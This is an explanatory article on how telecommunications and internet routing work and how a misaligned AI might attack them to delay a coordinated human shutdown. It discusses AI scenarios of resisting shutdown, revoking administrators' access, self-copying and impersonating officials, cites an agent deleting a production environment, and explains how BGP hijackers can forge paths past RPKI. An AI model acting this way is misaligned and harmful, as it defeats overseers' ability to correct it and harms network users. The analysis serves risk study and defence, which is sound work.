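# Attacks on telecommunications and the internet backbone as a means of hampering human coordination

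## How communications networks work and where they are controlled

Telecommunications networks are the masts, cables, exchanges and satellites that carry calls, messages and data. Attackers interfere with them for many reasons, and theft and espionage are among the most common. A less familiar reason is to stop people from organising, because a government, company or population that cannot communicate, or cannot trust what it hears, will be slow to respond to anything. A hostile state could want this in a war. In writing on AI safety, the attacker is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. How much either could achieve depends a good deal on how the networks work and who can change their settings.

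### From a handset in Leeds to a handset in Boston

When a woman in Leeds calls a colleague in Boston on her mobile phone or messages him through an app, her handset sends the call or message by radio to the nearest mast. The mast belongs to a carrier, a company that runs a phone or internet network for the public. *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communication Providers*, published by the UK regulator Ofcom, divides a carrier's network into the access part (the mast and its radio link), the backhaul that gathers traffic from many masts, the core, and the interconnects to other networks. There are typically 100 to 1,000 times as many backhaul sites as core sites. A mast often connects through a single backhaul site with no second route, so the loss of one such site cuts off little more than a district.

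The core of the network is concentrated in a small number of buildings, which hold the platforms that set up voice calls, the databases that check whether a phone belongs to a paying subscriber, and the servers that look up internet names. Ofcom expects carriers to run physically separate routes into each core site and to keep it running for at least five days without mains power. The trade association Comms Council UK (2026) repeats the five-day figure in its summary of the guidance. The core handles calls and messages separately.

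Current phones carry voice as data, and the handset starts a call by sending a set-up request to the carrier's voice platform. The platform must find which network serves the dialled number. Carriers keep registries for this, and some use the DNS (domain name system), the directory that turns names such as example.org into internet addresses. O'Reilly's *ENUM* describes how a gateway looks up the number in the DNS and gets back an internet calling address for the person at the other end. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, covers these look-ups in its *DNS and ENUM Guidelines for Service Providers and GRX and IPX Providers*. The request then crosses to the American carrier, often over IPX, a private worldwide network that joins carriers to one another. Ofcom wants voice interconnects kept apart from the internet because they are likely to carry emergency calls. The American core checks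 where the colleague's phone last registered, the phone rings, and speech is sent only after that.

The message travels over the public internet. The app has its server's name but not its address, so the phone sends the name to a DNS resolver, usually one in the carrier's core. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it works down a hierarchy, querying the root servers, then the servers for the domain's ending (such as .org), then the server that holds that domain's records. The app can't contact its server until it gets the address, so if the resolver fails, the phone looks to its owner much as if it had no internet, even with a perfect signal.

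Traffic is routed to that address using BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), which networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. A network that holds a block of addresses announces the block to its neighbours, each neighbour adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on, and routers across the internet build up tables of possible routes. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers the narrower block. If they cover the same block, the choice usually depends on the operator's commercial preferences and the length of the path. Routers look up each message's destination in a table that BGP has already filled in and keeps current, so one changed announcement can redirect traffic from around the world within minutes.

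Internet routing and DNS originally had no way to check that a route announcement or a DNS answer was genuine. Operators have since added signed records for routes (RPKI) and signatures for DNS answers (DNSSEC), but coverage is partial.

Once it has an address and a route, the message crosses an interconnect to the backbone, the long-distance, high-capacity links and routers that connect networks. Some networks interconnect by peering, which Capacity Media defines as internet providers exchanging traffic for their own customers but not for third parties. To reach the rest of the internet, a smaller network generally pays a larger one. On the coast, the message reaches a landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore and meets the fibre on land. It crosses the Atlantic as pulses of light to another landing station, then travels to the data centre of the company that runs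 the app. From there it passes through the core and backhaul of the colleague's carrier to a mast in Boston. The reply passes through the same kinds of equipment, but not necessarily by the same path, because each network sets its own outgoing routes.

The phone call also has to cross the Atlantic. IPX has separate addressing and contracts from the internet, but its operators generally rent capacity in the same undersea cables, so a cable fault can affect both. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) explains that when one cable breaks, operators reroute traffic over spare capacity elsewhere. Several faults at once can use up that capacity.

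### Links, signalling and management systems

Three layers run through this journey, and the difference between them matters more to an attacker than the geography does.

A communications network has three layers, which network engineers call the forwarding (or user) plane, the control plane and the management plane. The forwarding plane carries the traffic, and includes undersea cables and the part of a router that moves data from one port to another. The control plane decides where the traffic goes, using signalling such as the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) and the set-up request for a phone call. The management plane consists of the computers and accounts through which a carrier's staff configure, monitor and repair the network. For example, one engineer could use a management server to send new settings to several hundred routers in one night.

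Whoever controls a network's management systems can also affect its links and signalling. According to *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a reference document on network terminology (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), signalling in most internet routers is spread across the network's devices, while management is traditionally centralised and governs both the devices and their signalling. Management tools can also write all or part of a device's forwarding rules at once, although operators are expected to do this sparingly.

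A person with the right administrator's login can switch off the port that faces an undersea cable, which stops its traffic without damaging it. With the same login, that person can edit the list of addresses that the carrier's routers announce, and the routers will pass a false announcement to their neighbours just as they would a true one. Administrator access can similarly be used to change the answers that the carrier's DNS resolvers give. None of this requires a flaw in BGP or a ship to cut the cable, because the equipment is working as configured.

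The *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the management plane as "the most powerful part of the network infrastructure" and therefore the primary target for anyone who means to disrupt a network. The components it lists as overseeing the rest include login services, firewalls and the systems that record and monitor activity. An intruder who controls those may be able to alter what the carrier's staff see, or lock them out. DSIT therefore tells carriers to assume that attackers have already got into such components unnoticed, and to rebuild them periodically from a known good state.

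Staff manage most equipment in-band, over the same network that they are managing, so a network failure can cut them off from the controls they need to repair it. Out-of-band access gives them a way to reach and repair equipment that does not depend on the failed network. Ofcom describes it as an additional path to key equipment such as routers, switches and transmission gear, but it does not usually extend to all equipment.

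Management access extends only to the equipment a carrier runs. A login at a carrier in Leeds does not give access to another carrier's routers in Boston. False signalling can cross between networks, but the receiving networks may reject it. One carrier may also run several separate management systems. A hostile configuration usually leaves the hardware intact, so engineers who can enter the building and have a clean copy of the old settings may be able to restore them.

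### What an attacker can do with control

Whoever controls a network can use it to disrupt, redirect or watch communication, or to impersonate others. Disrupting means stopping or degrading communication, whether for a country, a town or a single phone number. Redirecting means sending traffic somewhere other than where the sender meant it to go. Watching means reading or recording it. Impersonating means sending something that the recipient believes came from someone else, such as a call that displays a ministry's number, a copy of a bank's website at the bank's own address, or an emergency alert that no authority issued.

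Redirection, disruption, watching and impersonation overlap. An attacker who redirects traffic can disrupt it by sending it to a dead end, watch it by copying it before passing it on, or impersonate the real destination by answering in its place. In a presentation of its X.805 security architecture, ITU (2005), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, used different categories: destruction, removal, interruption, disclosure and corruption. The first three are forms of disruption, disclosure corresponds to watching, and corruption (altering data) overlaps with impersonation. Redirection is not listed, probably because the list covers harms to information and redirection is a means to those harms.

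What an attacker can do depends on the layer. A dragged anchor can only disrupt service, while a tap on a fibre lets someone watch traffic. False signalling lets an attacker redirect traffic, and through that carry out the other actions, for as long as other networks accept it. Management access allows all four and also lets the attacker choose individual targets. The tools a carrier uses to suspend one unpaid account can cut off one official while the neighbours' phones work normally. Many carriers also run lawful-intercept systems, which carry out wiretaps ordered by a court or government, so the equipment for monitoring a chosen subscriber is already in place.

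Surveillance can capture the content of messages or only their metadata. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, hides the content from everyone in between. It leaves some metadata exposed, so the carrier can still see when a phone was active, roughly where it was, and often which service it contacted. That may be enough for someone trying to find out who is organising a response. Surveillance is also harder to notice than an outage. Users notice a dead phone within minutes, whereas DSIT warns that attacks on the management plane can go undetected for years.

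### What a coordinated response needs from the network

In a coordinated response, people and institutions notice a threat, agree what to do and act together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes anything in control of its affairs, from a household to a state, as repeatedly sensing its surroundings, deciding and intervening. One management model cited in the paper includes a communications network as a separate part of this loop, because a sensor is useless if its readings do not reach whoever assesses them.

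Detecting an attack depends on many people reporting what they see to a few who can compare the reports. A member of the public with a dead phone cannot tell a local fault from an attack. Emergency services may see a sudden change in the number of calls. Network engineers see far more, but mainly of their own company's equipment, so they have to talk to their counterparts at other carriers. If the attacker is an AI, the company that built it may hold the only logs of what it did. Misconfiguration, accidents and software failures can cause similar disruption, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry in the UK government's risk register, so somebody has to rule those out. UK carriers must report an incident to the regulator and should consider asking DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre for help, and both steps themselves require a phone call or a message.

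Deciding involves fewer people and very little data. A minister, the heads of the affected carriers, some engineers and the managers of an AI company could do it over a single voice line. But they need to be able to question one another, be sure who is speaking, and keep the attacker from listening. If the threat crosses borders, governments also need to talk to each other, since one may need another to shut down a data centre on its territory. Chin and colleagues count it as a complete loss of control when a group cannot "come together" to choose its goals, as well as when the group has ceased to exist.

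Acting on a decision involves still more people. Engineers at several carriers may have to block the same false route. Data-centre staff may have to cut power to particular machines, perhaps at an agreed moment. Police and ambulance dispatchers need instructions, and the public needs to hear what to do and believe it. Most of these messages go from one sender to many recipients, so a radio broadcast can carry them, but recipients also have to report back, or the people in charge will not know whether anybody did what they asked.

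### The misaligned-AI scenario

Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system may come out of training with goals that differ from the ones its developers wanted. If it can plan, it can also work out that people who discover the difference will retrain it or switch it off, and that either would stop it from pursuing those goals. Switching off a system that runs in many data centres, in several countries, takes a coordinated response, so the system has a reason to interfere with the network. In the scenario it gains management access to carriers, either by breaking in as human intruders do or because the carriers had already put it in charge of their equipment, and uses that access to delay the response or mislead the people making it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a similar story about electricity, in which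 AIs that aim only to optimise the grid end up blocking human intervention and seizing control of energy systems. An AI may not even need to seize control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that where communications rely on an AI-run process, turning it off may disrupt services that people need, so they may hesitate even when they have the authority and the means to do it; independent fallback systems and staff who still know how to run things by hand make the decision easier. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI gaining control of anything. All of this is hypothetical, and an obvious difficulty with the scenario is that an AI spread across many data centres also depends on backbone links.

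## Three views of what control of communications would achieve

No AI has yet attacked a country's communications to stop people organising against it, so writers who discuss the possibility reason from theory, exercises and the history of other disasters. Some think that cutting off communications among the people who would have to respond could decide the outcome. Others expect widespread disruption that ends within days or weeks. A third group gives reasons to think that an attacker would keep the networks running, because it could use them to eavesdrop, to deceive people and, if it were an AI, to run itself.

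All three views assume an attacker that can break into networks largely by itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (June 2025) judged that specialised AI tools could complete every stage of a cyberattack alone or nearly alone, except the last, in which the intruder does whatever it broke in to do. The tools still had to be joined into one system. Chin and colleagues (July 2026) cite a 2025 espionage operation that went some way towards this. A group allegedly working for a state manipulated Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, into doing much of the hands-on work of the intrusions, at a rate no human team could match. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these cases are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now. But they concern breaking in. Holding several carriers at once while their engineers try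 to take them back is harder, and neither case provides much evidence about it.

### Freezing communications could be decisive

The argument for a decisive effect starts from a definition of control. Chin and colleagues say a group is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a government that cannot convene, for instance because of a pandemic, has lost control even if every minister is healthy. An AI could cause a cabinet or a company board to lose control in the same way by freezing communications or transport. It would not need superhuman intelligence or a plan, since causing a simple fault in the trains or the internet service might be enough.

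The same paper lists ways the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening can break, and an attack on communications could cause most of them at once. Information can arrive too late to be useful. People with too many options and too little time may choose none of them. The right action can come at the wrong time. If six carriers agree to block a false route at noon but three don't get the message until two, those three may keep using the route for two more hours. Defenders can also run out of capacity. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once, and a repair team may similarly be overwhelmed by many faults at once.

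Failure may also come suddenly. Chin and colleagues use the example of the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five. Communications could plausibly fail in a similar way. A cabinet with ten channels can still hold a meeting after losing nine of them, but not after losing the tenth.

In their account, humanity as a whole has been protected because its institutions tend to fail in different ways and at different times. They think AI could weaken that protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses had built into their own software, according to a 2025 estimate that the paper cites. If two rival carriers and the regulator's incident team all depend on the same model, one fault or one misaligned system could affect all three.

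Published scenarios take the idea further. *The Loss of Control Playbook* retells one by Kalra and Boudreaux in which organisations rapidly adopt an AI because it sharply reduces incidents. The AI comes to treat human delays as a risk and revokes administrators' access, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. It has copied itself into firmware and backups, and it resists when people try to take it offline. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Players acted as members of a National Security Council committee and had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise began with the committee already convened, which an attack on communications might prevent.

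An AI attacker might also be harder to stop than a human one. A state that attacks another's networks may call off the attack to avoid retaliation. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats of retaliation would work on a self-preserving AI outside human control. Once such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions and even military force might have little effect on it. The defenders would then have to end the attack themselves.

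The evidence for all this is thin. Chin and colleagues' main real example is an incident in December 2025, when Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, deleted and rebuilt the environment of a service called Cost Explorer. They report a regional outage of over 13 hours. They also say that AI agents at Amazon disrupted communications globally. That seems an overstatement, since they themselves call the outage regional, it affected a tool that customers use to track their bills, and it did not stop a government from meeting.

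Paralysing a government is also not catastrophic in itself, because control often returns once somebody repairs the fault, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. For the paralysis to be decisive, something irreversible has to happen before it ends, and writers on AI takeover seldom say what. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives part of an answer by noting that disruption in one domain can weaken the institutions that manage another. A health ministry that cannot reach its laboratories, for instance, will be slow to detect an epidemic. The same paper warns against treating evidence of a harmful mechanism as evidence that the harm would be permanent.

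### The disruption would be wide but would not last

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, has made the best-known case against expecting collapse. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) examines stories in which a cyberattack brings down infrastructure and causes the economy or society to collapse. In one, from a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack wrecks or seriously disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with a million dollars and 20 people. Lawson grants, for the sake of argument, that hackers could cause mass disruption, and asks whether collapse would follow.

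Lawson relies heavily on the history of bombing. In the 1920s, airpower theorists such as B. H. Liddell Hart argued that a modern state was so interdependent that a sudden attack from the air could paralyse it. New York had several blackouts in the 1930s without severe disorder, but the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. The Second World War tested their theory severely. Bombers destroyed more cities than in any earlier war, yet the cities kept working, and Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war than before it. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored power to some areas, and staff from 12 banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments. Lawson finds similar resilience in later disasters, and quotes the historian Joseph Konvitz, who thought the strategists had given technology too much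 credit for making cities work and people too little.

Predictions about computer attacks have been no more accurate so far. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared a wave of attacks on the country in 2007 to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn later called the attacks' immediate effects minimal or nonexistent.

Lawson also thinks that exaggeration is itself harmful. Fear of German bombing contributed to Britain's reluctance to confront Hitler earlier, and one study found that excessive precautions against panic made people more anxious than the bombs did. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) adds that exaggeration helps Russia, whose information operations aim to erode trust in national infrastructure. It would presumably also help any attacker who wants people to stop believing their phones and screens.

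The structure of the internet is another reason to expect limits on what an attack could achieve, at least in some countries. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) argues that a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States because its internet is so complex and has so many parts. The argument concerns governments, but an intruder would face the same complexity without a government's power to give orders. The essay still treats the effects of a successful shutdown as serious. Even a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, a minor event by comparison, crippled 8.5 million computers and led to the cancellation of 2,200 flights in the United States. *The Loss of Control Playbook* estimates that the scenario in which an AI locks out administrators would cost roughly as much as a severe hurricane, somewhere between Sandy in 2012 and Maria in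 2017. Both hurricanes were terrible for the places they hit, but neither came close to ending the American government's ability to act.

Satellites illustrate in more detail why an attacker's position might weaken with time. Suppose a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at almost all mental work, takes command of several hundred commercial satellites belonging to ten or fifteen operators but has no foothold on the ground. It can easily cause disruption. Mobile masts must agree on the time to within a few microseconds and generally get it from navigation satellites, so false timing signals could degrade phone service over a wide area. The AI could also put false pictures on satellite television. Coercion is harder. The AI might offer to stop interfering with an airport's navigation in return for a concession, or threaten to release images that embarrass an official, but the other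 side can refuse and wait. Control might be possible in a few places that depend on satellites, such as some Pacific islands, where the AI could dominate what people see and hear until somebody restores another channel.

The defenders have more backups. Less than 5% of the world's communications go by satellite, so most users can switch to cables. Without GPS, a rubidium clock can keep a network's timing accurate for about 73 hours, and a caesium clock for about eight months. Once the AI attacks openly, operators can work out which satellites it controls and shut off the ground stations that command them, and the AI cannot launch replacements. A complete loss of GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19, which the country withstood.

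Much of this assumes that the AI controls only satellites. An AI that also had management access to the carriers could interfere with the cables that everyone would be switching to. Lawson's evidence has a different gap. His cases are about whether societies hold together under years of bombing, but an attacker who only wants to keep a few hundred people from agreeing on something in time doesn't need a society to collapse. If the decision is due on the second day of the disruption, the attack can succeed even if the country recovers within a week.

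### Working networks may be worth more than broken ones

The AI with the satellites is most effective while undetected. This suggests another possibility, that a capable attacker would prefer not to break anything. No single author seems to have set out this view in full, but several people working on other questions have supplied the parts.

One part concerns the AI's own need for a working connection. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assessed ways people might stop a rogue AI, including shutting down the internet by manipulating routing, disrupting the DNS or physically disconnecting equipment. He concluded that a shutdown could impede the AI's spread and the coordination of its copies. In the first view, the same action is a weapon for the AI. Vermeer thought it a poor option for people because the technical barriers are formidable, the damage to essential services would be severe, and the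 internet has so much redundancy that a shutdown would probably be incomplete. The redundancy favours the second view, since an AI would run into it too. Generous and colleagues list abilities that would make a rogue AI dangerous, including two that need a working connection, copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting itself up on rented cloud servers.

Attackers may also leave the network running so they can use it for surveillance. The Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon got into American carriers and used its access to spy. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes a scenario in which a state orders an AI agent to disrupt an election. The agent monitors social media and the news to choose when to take down the electoral commission's systems. The outage is narrow, and the agent could not time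 it this way if wider communications were down. An AI that could read carriers' internal messages would also learn how people planned to respond to it. Generous and colleagues complain that developers already train AI on public discussion of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans.

An attacker who wants to persuade or deceive people needs them to be connected, and impersonation works only on a channel they still trust. Lawson (2019), in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, expects future attacks to resemble Russian interference in the 2016 American election more than a surprise bombardment, and to begin with something as harmless-looking as an email. His prediction therefore supports the third view as well as the second. Generous and colleagues mention a controversial experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions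 about 15% of the time.

An intruder that cuts a network also alerts the country's engineers and loses most of its ability to listen. If it keeps listening, it can still cut the network later. *Taking Down the Internet* (Conn, 2016) reported the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that somebody, probably a large state, was testing the defences of the companies that keep the internet running. Schneier thought the tests looked like a military calibrating its weapons. Nobody has taken the internet down in the ten years since. Perhaps nobody could, or perhaps those who could found it more useful in working order, but the public record is not enough to tell which.

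A misaligned AI's preference for working networks would probably change with circumstances. An AI with few copies and no hardware of its own has a strong reason to keep the internet running. If engineers are about to switch it off, it has much less to lose by causing an outage. It may not have to choose between the two, because access to network management systems would let it cut off individual targets and leave the rest of the network running. The third view therefore seems more convincing about the months before the AI is discovered than about the last few hours before a shutdown.

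### A test based on delay

The three views are hard to compare directly because one is about decisions, another is about recovery and the third is about what an attacker would want. They can be compared by looking at delay. An attack on communications matters if it delays defenders in noticing, deciding and acting by more time than they have to spare.

Let W be the hours between the start of the threat and the point after which stopping it no longer helps. Let N, D and A be the hours that noticing, deciding and acting take when the networks work. The defenders then have W − (N + D + A) hours to spare. If the attack adds n, d and a hours to the three stages, it changes the outcome when

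n + d + a > W − (N + D + A).

The added delay n can be negative, because a blackout may draw attention to a threat that nobody would otherwise have noticed until the following day. W can change too, since an AI that cuts its own links may need longer to finish what it was doing. If the time to spare was already negative before the attack on communications, the defenders would have been too late anyway and the attack made no difference.

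How much time defenders need depends largely on what they have to do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case, in which a rogue AI has spread only to a limited number of data centres that people can easily locate and shut off, and a more pessimistic one, in which many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The two cases below are loosely based on these, and all the numbers are invented.

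In the first case, a misaligned AI runs in two known data centres and needs 20 hours to copy itself elsewhere. It causes an obvious phone and internet outage across the capital. The outage brings engineers in early, which shortens the response by an hour. But ministers then have to meet in person, which adds five hours, and a messenger has to drive to the data centres, which adds two.

In the second case, copies of the AI run at forty sites in a dozen countries, and staff have to shut them all down at about the same time, or any still running will spread again. The AI needs 120 hours. Without causing an outage, it alters fault reports so carriers don't see that they share a problem, and it impersonates officials until everybody has to check who is calling.

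| | Two data centres, loud outage | Forty sites, quiet interference |
|---|---|---|
| Hours until stopping the AI no longer helps | 20 | 120 |
| Noticing: usual hours, and change | 4, −1 | 48, +20 |
| Deciding: usual hours, and change | 3, +5 | 36, +12 |
| Acting: usual hours, and change | 1, +2 | 24, +10 |
| Hours to spare before the attack | 12 | 12 |
| Total delay added | 6 | 42 |

The defenders have 12 hours to spare in both cases. In the first, they lose six hours and still stop the AI. In the second, they lose 42 and fail, although every phone worked throughout, and the delay in noticing would have been enough by itself to defeat them. If the AI with forty sites had instead caused a blackout that brought discovery forward by 30 hours but slowed deciding and acting by 20 hours each, the defenders would have lost ten hours in total and just managed to stop it. Slightly different numbers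 would reverse that result, so the example can't settle which kind of attack is worse. But it does show that the length of an outage, which news reports usually give, is only one of the things that matter.

When W is short, a small delay may be enough. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026) describes a fictional terrorist attack used in interviews about how first responders cope with disruption. The attackers report shooters at two synagogues to draw police away from the real target, tie up emergency operators with silent calls, and jam radios around the scene. They need responders to arrive late and then struggle to organise, which does not require bringing down a network.

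Preparation can reduce the effect of an attack on communications. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) suggests comprehensive emergency response protocols for such incidents. People who have already agreed who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence, need to exchange fewer messages during an incident, so D is smaller and an attack delays them less. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a cyber crisis where criminals were exploiting a government-backed AI model. How much such practice would help in a communications attack would depend on whether the players ever had to manage without their phones.

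### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what numbers belong in the test, and it comes down to five questions.

1. How much of the network could one attacker hold, and for how long? The first view needs an attacker who can silence enough channels to keep a government from meeting. The second relies on separate carriers, spare routes and repair crews to prevent that, although repair capacity has limits, especially for undersea cables. Past route hijacks, DNS failures, intrusions and cable breaks can show how far the effects of a single cause spread and how long engineers took to undo them. An intrusion that silenced several independent carriers for days would count strongly for the first view.

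2. What do people do without it? Lawson's evidence suggests that they improvise, and do it well. But it mostly concerns rescue, order and morale. Shutdowns and large outages would be more informative if somebody recorded how long it took organised groups to reach a decision and carry it out, since a calm population can still be a slow one.

3. Can people trust what still gets through? If they can't, the attacker can add delay without an outage, as in the case of the forty sites. False alerts and hijacked broadcasts give some evidence, particularly on how many people believed them and how soon a correction reached them. It also matters whether encryption and simple habits such as calling back on a known number still work when the carrier itself is hostile.

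4. Who has other channels? Armed forces and emergency services have radio networks of their own, and some officials have satellite phones. The engineers at a carrier, or the night shift at a data centre, may have neither, and a response could depend on them just as much. What would help here is a record of which backup systems worked in real outages, and which turned out to run over the network that had failed.

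5. Could an AI spare its own links? If it could not, cutting the network would slow the AI along with its opponents, and the third view would be right about what it would prefer. To find out, one would need to know where copies of such a system would run, how much they would have to communicate, and how precisely anyone has managed to cut off some users of a network while leaving others connected.

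## How far a false internet route can spread

In a BGP hijack, a network deliberately announces routes to addresses that belong to someone else. A route leak, in which a route spreads beyond the networks that should have it, can do similar damage but is usually a mistake. False routes leave a better public record than most attacks on communications, because monitoring projects collect routing tables from hundreds of networks, known as vantage points. Analysts can use these tables to work out how far a false route spread and how long it lasted.

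### How a router picks a route

An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of internet address, is a 32-bit number, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. Networks announce addresses in blocks such as 203.0.113.0/24, where the number after the slash is how many leading bits every address in the block shares. This block, which standards bodies reserve for documentation, covers the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A /25 covers half as many, and a /16 covers 65,536.

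Suppose a health ministry announces 203.0.113.0/24 and runs its website at 203.0.113.10. A hijacker in another country announces 203.0.113.0/25, which covers the addresses ending in 0 to 127. A router that has accepted both announcements will send traffic for the website to the hijacker, because the /25 is the narrower of the two blocks that contain the address. It will do so even if the ministry is next door and the hijacker is twelve networks away, since routers compare path lengths only between routes to the same block. Mail for the ministry's server at 203.0.113.200 still arrives, because only the ministry's route covers that address. (Most real networks ignore IPv4 routes narrower than a /24, so a real hijacker would look for a victim who announces a larger block and would announce a /24 inside it.)

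If the hijacker announced the same /24 as the ministry, most traffic from networks near the hijacker would go to the hijacker, while most traffic from networks near the ministry would still reach the ministry.

If the hijacker discards the traffic, the ministry's website appears to be down to anyone on an affected network, even though the server is running normally. Recording the traffic and passing it on is harder, because the hijacker needs enough capacity to carry it and a path to the ministry that the false route has not diverted. Either way, the people trying to reach the ministry still have a working internet connection and may not realise that they have lost one destination.

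In the best-known case, in 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. The route spread abroad and disrupted YouTube worldwide. In *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026), Madory, director of internet analysis at the network-monitoring company Kentik, describes such incidents as both intentional and accidental, since the operator means to hijack the addresses, but only in its own country.

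### What RPKI checks and what it misses

RPKI lets the holder of an address block sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record that lists the block, the number of the network that may announce it and, optionally, the narrowest block that network may announce. The ministry's record might authorise network 64500 to announce 203.0.113.0/24 and nothing narrower. Other networks can check each announcement they receive against these records. The hijacker's /25 is invalid because it comes from the wrong network and is too narrow, so a network that validates routes will reject it.

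Validating networks accept a route even if no record covers its address block. Job Snijders, an internet engineer, defends this in a comment on *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. He argues that if networks refused every route without a record, a registry's mistake that wiped out the records could leave nobody able to reach anything.

On 1 April 2026, records covered 61.7% of IPv4 routes and 65.5% of newer IPv6 routes, according to Gorman (2026) in *Routing Security Update*, a presentation from the North American registry. A later count in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* is slightly higher. Roughly a third of routes therefore lack this protection, and the rest are protected only where other networks check. A network that rejects a false route can still be harmed if it hands its traffic to a neighbour that accepted the route.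 *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026), which traced the paths of test traffic from 1,811 networks, reports a case of this, but also notes that invalid routes reach fewer networks as checking spreads.

Twitter's experience is a fairly good natural experiment on whether signed route records limit the spread of false routes. During the Myanmar coup in February 2021, a local provider trying to block Twitter leaked its false routes and disrupted the service around the region. Twitter then signed records for all its routes. When a Russian provider made the same mistake a year later, the effect abroad was much smaller. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) describes a far larger leak that signed records also limited. On 1 May 2025, the American internet provider Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes for several hours. All but seven were invalid, and much of the internet was unaffected.

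RPKI is much weaker against someone trying to get past it. A ROA covers only the last number on an announcement's path, the network where the route is supposed to have started. The hijacker can leave the ministry's number, 64500, in that position and put its own number, say 64510, before it, as though it were the ministry's internet provider. The route then counts as valid as long as the block is no narrower than the record allows. With the strict record above, the hijacker can announce only the /24, which will often lose to the ministry's own route because its path is longer. If the ministry had carelessly authorised narrower blocks too, the hijacker could announce one of those with the same forged ending and win wherever networks accepted it.

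### The newer check on paths

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a newer type of RPKI record in which a network lists the providers that connect it to the rest of the internet. If the ministry's record lists only network 64501, a network that checks ASPA will reject any route that shows 64510 in the provider's place. ASPA also catches many leaks, because it reveals when a customer has passed a route from one of its providers to another.

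A hijacker could insert the genuine provider into the forged path. APNIC (2026) says that this makes the path longer and so less attractive to routers, and that it works only if the next network in the path has not published a record of its own. The extra length matters only when two routes cover the same block, because a route to a narrower block wins however long its path is. In *ASPA*, an explanation from the internet company Cloudflare, Zhang and Herdes write that a provider can also deceive its own customers by claiming a nonexistent direct link to the victim, since ASPA records cover only relationships between customers and providers. An intruder inside a large carrier could deceive that carrier's customers in the same way.

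ASPA adoption is low but rising quickly. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that the number of networks with an ASPA record grew from 87 to 556 during 2025, or about 0.5% of all networks. By 2 September 2026 it was 2,543, or 2.89%, according to a count cited in Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*. Checking records is harder than publishing them, and although some operators do it, including the large backbone company Hurricane Electric, APNIC described the level of checking on the public internet in July as low.

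### Telegram in June, Hetzner in August

Two hijacks in the summer of 2026 show how much difference the signed records can make. In June, India ordered a week-long block on the messaging app Telegram because cheating networks were using it to target candidates for a medical entrance exam. The carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses on 16 June at 07:17 UTC and discarding the traffic that arrived. As in 2008, the routes leaked abroad. But Telegram had signed records for all its routes, and the false route for one block of its addresses reached only 1.6% of Kentik's vantage points.

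Telegram responded by announcing narrower address blocks inside the ones Rcom had taken, which brought the traffic back. At 16:14 Rcom began announcing the narrower blocks too, and some traffic was misdirected again until Rcom withdrew them. Madory thinks the incident would have stayed inside India if Rcom's one international provider and two other Indian networks had rejected invalid routes. None of this helped Telegram's users in India, who needed a virtual private network (VPN) to reach the service. RPKI can limit how a carrier's false routes affect people elsewhere, but Rcom's own customers still relied on Rcom to carry their traffic.

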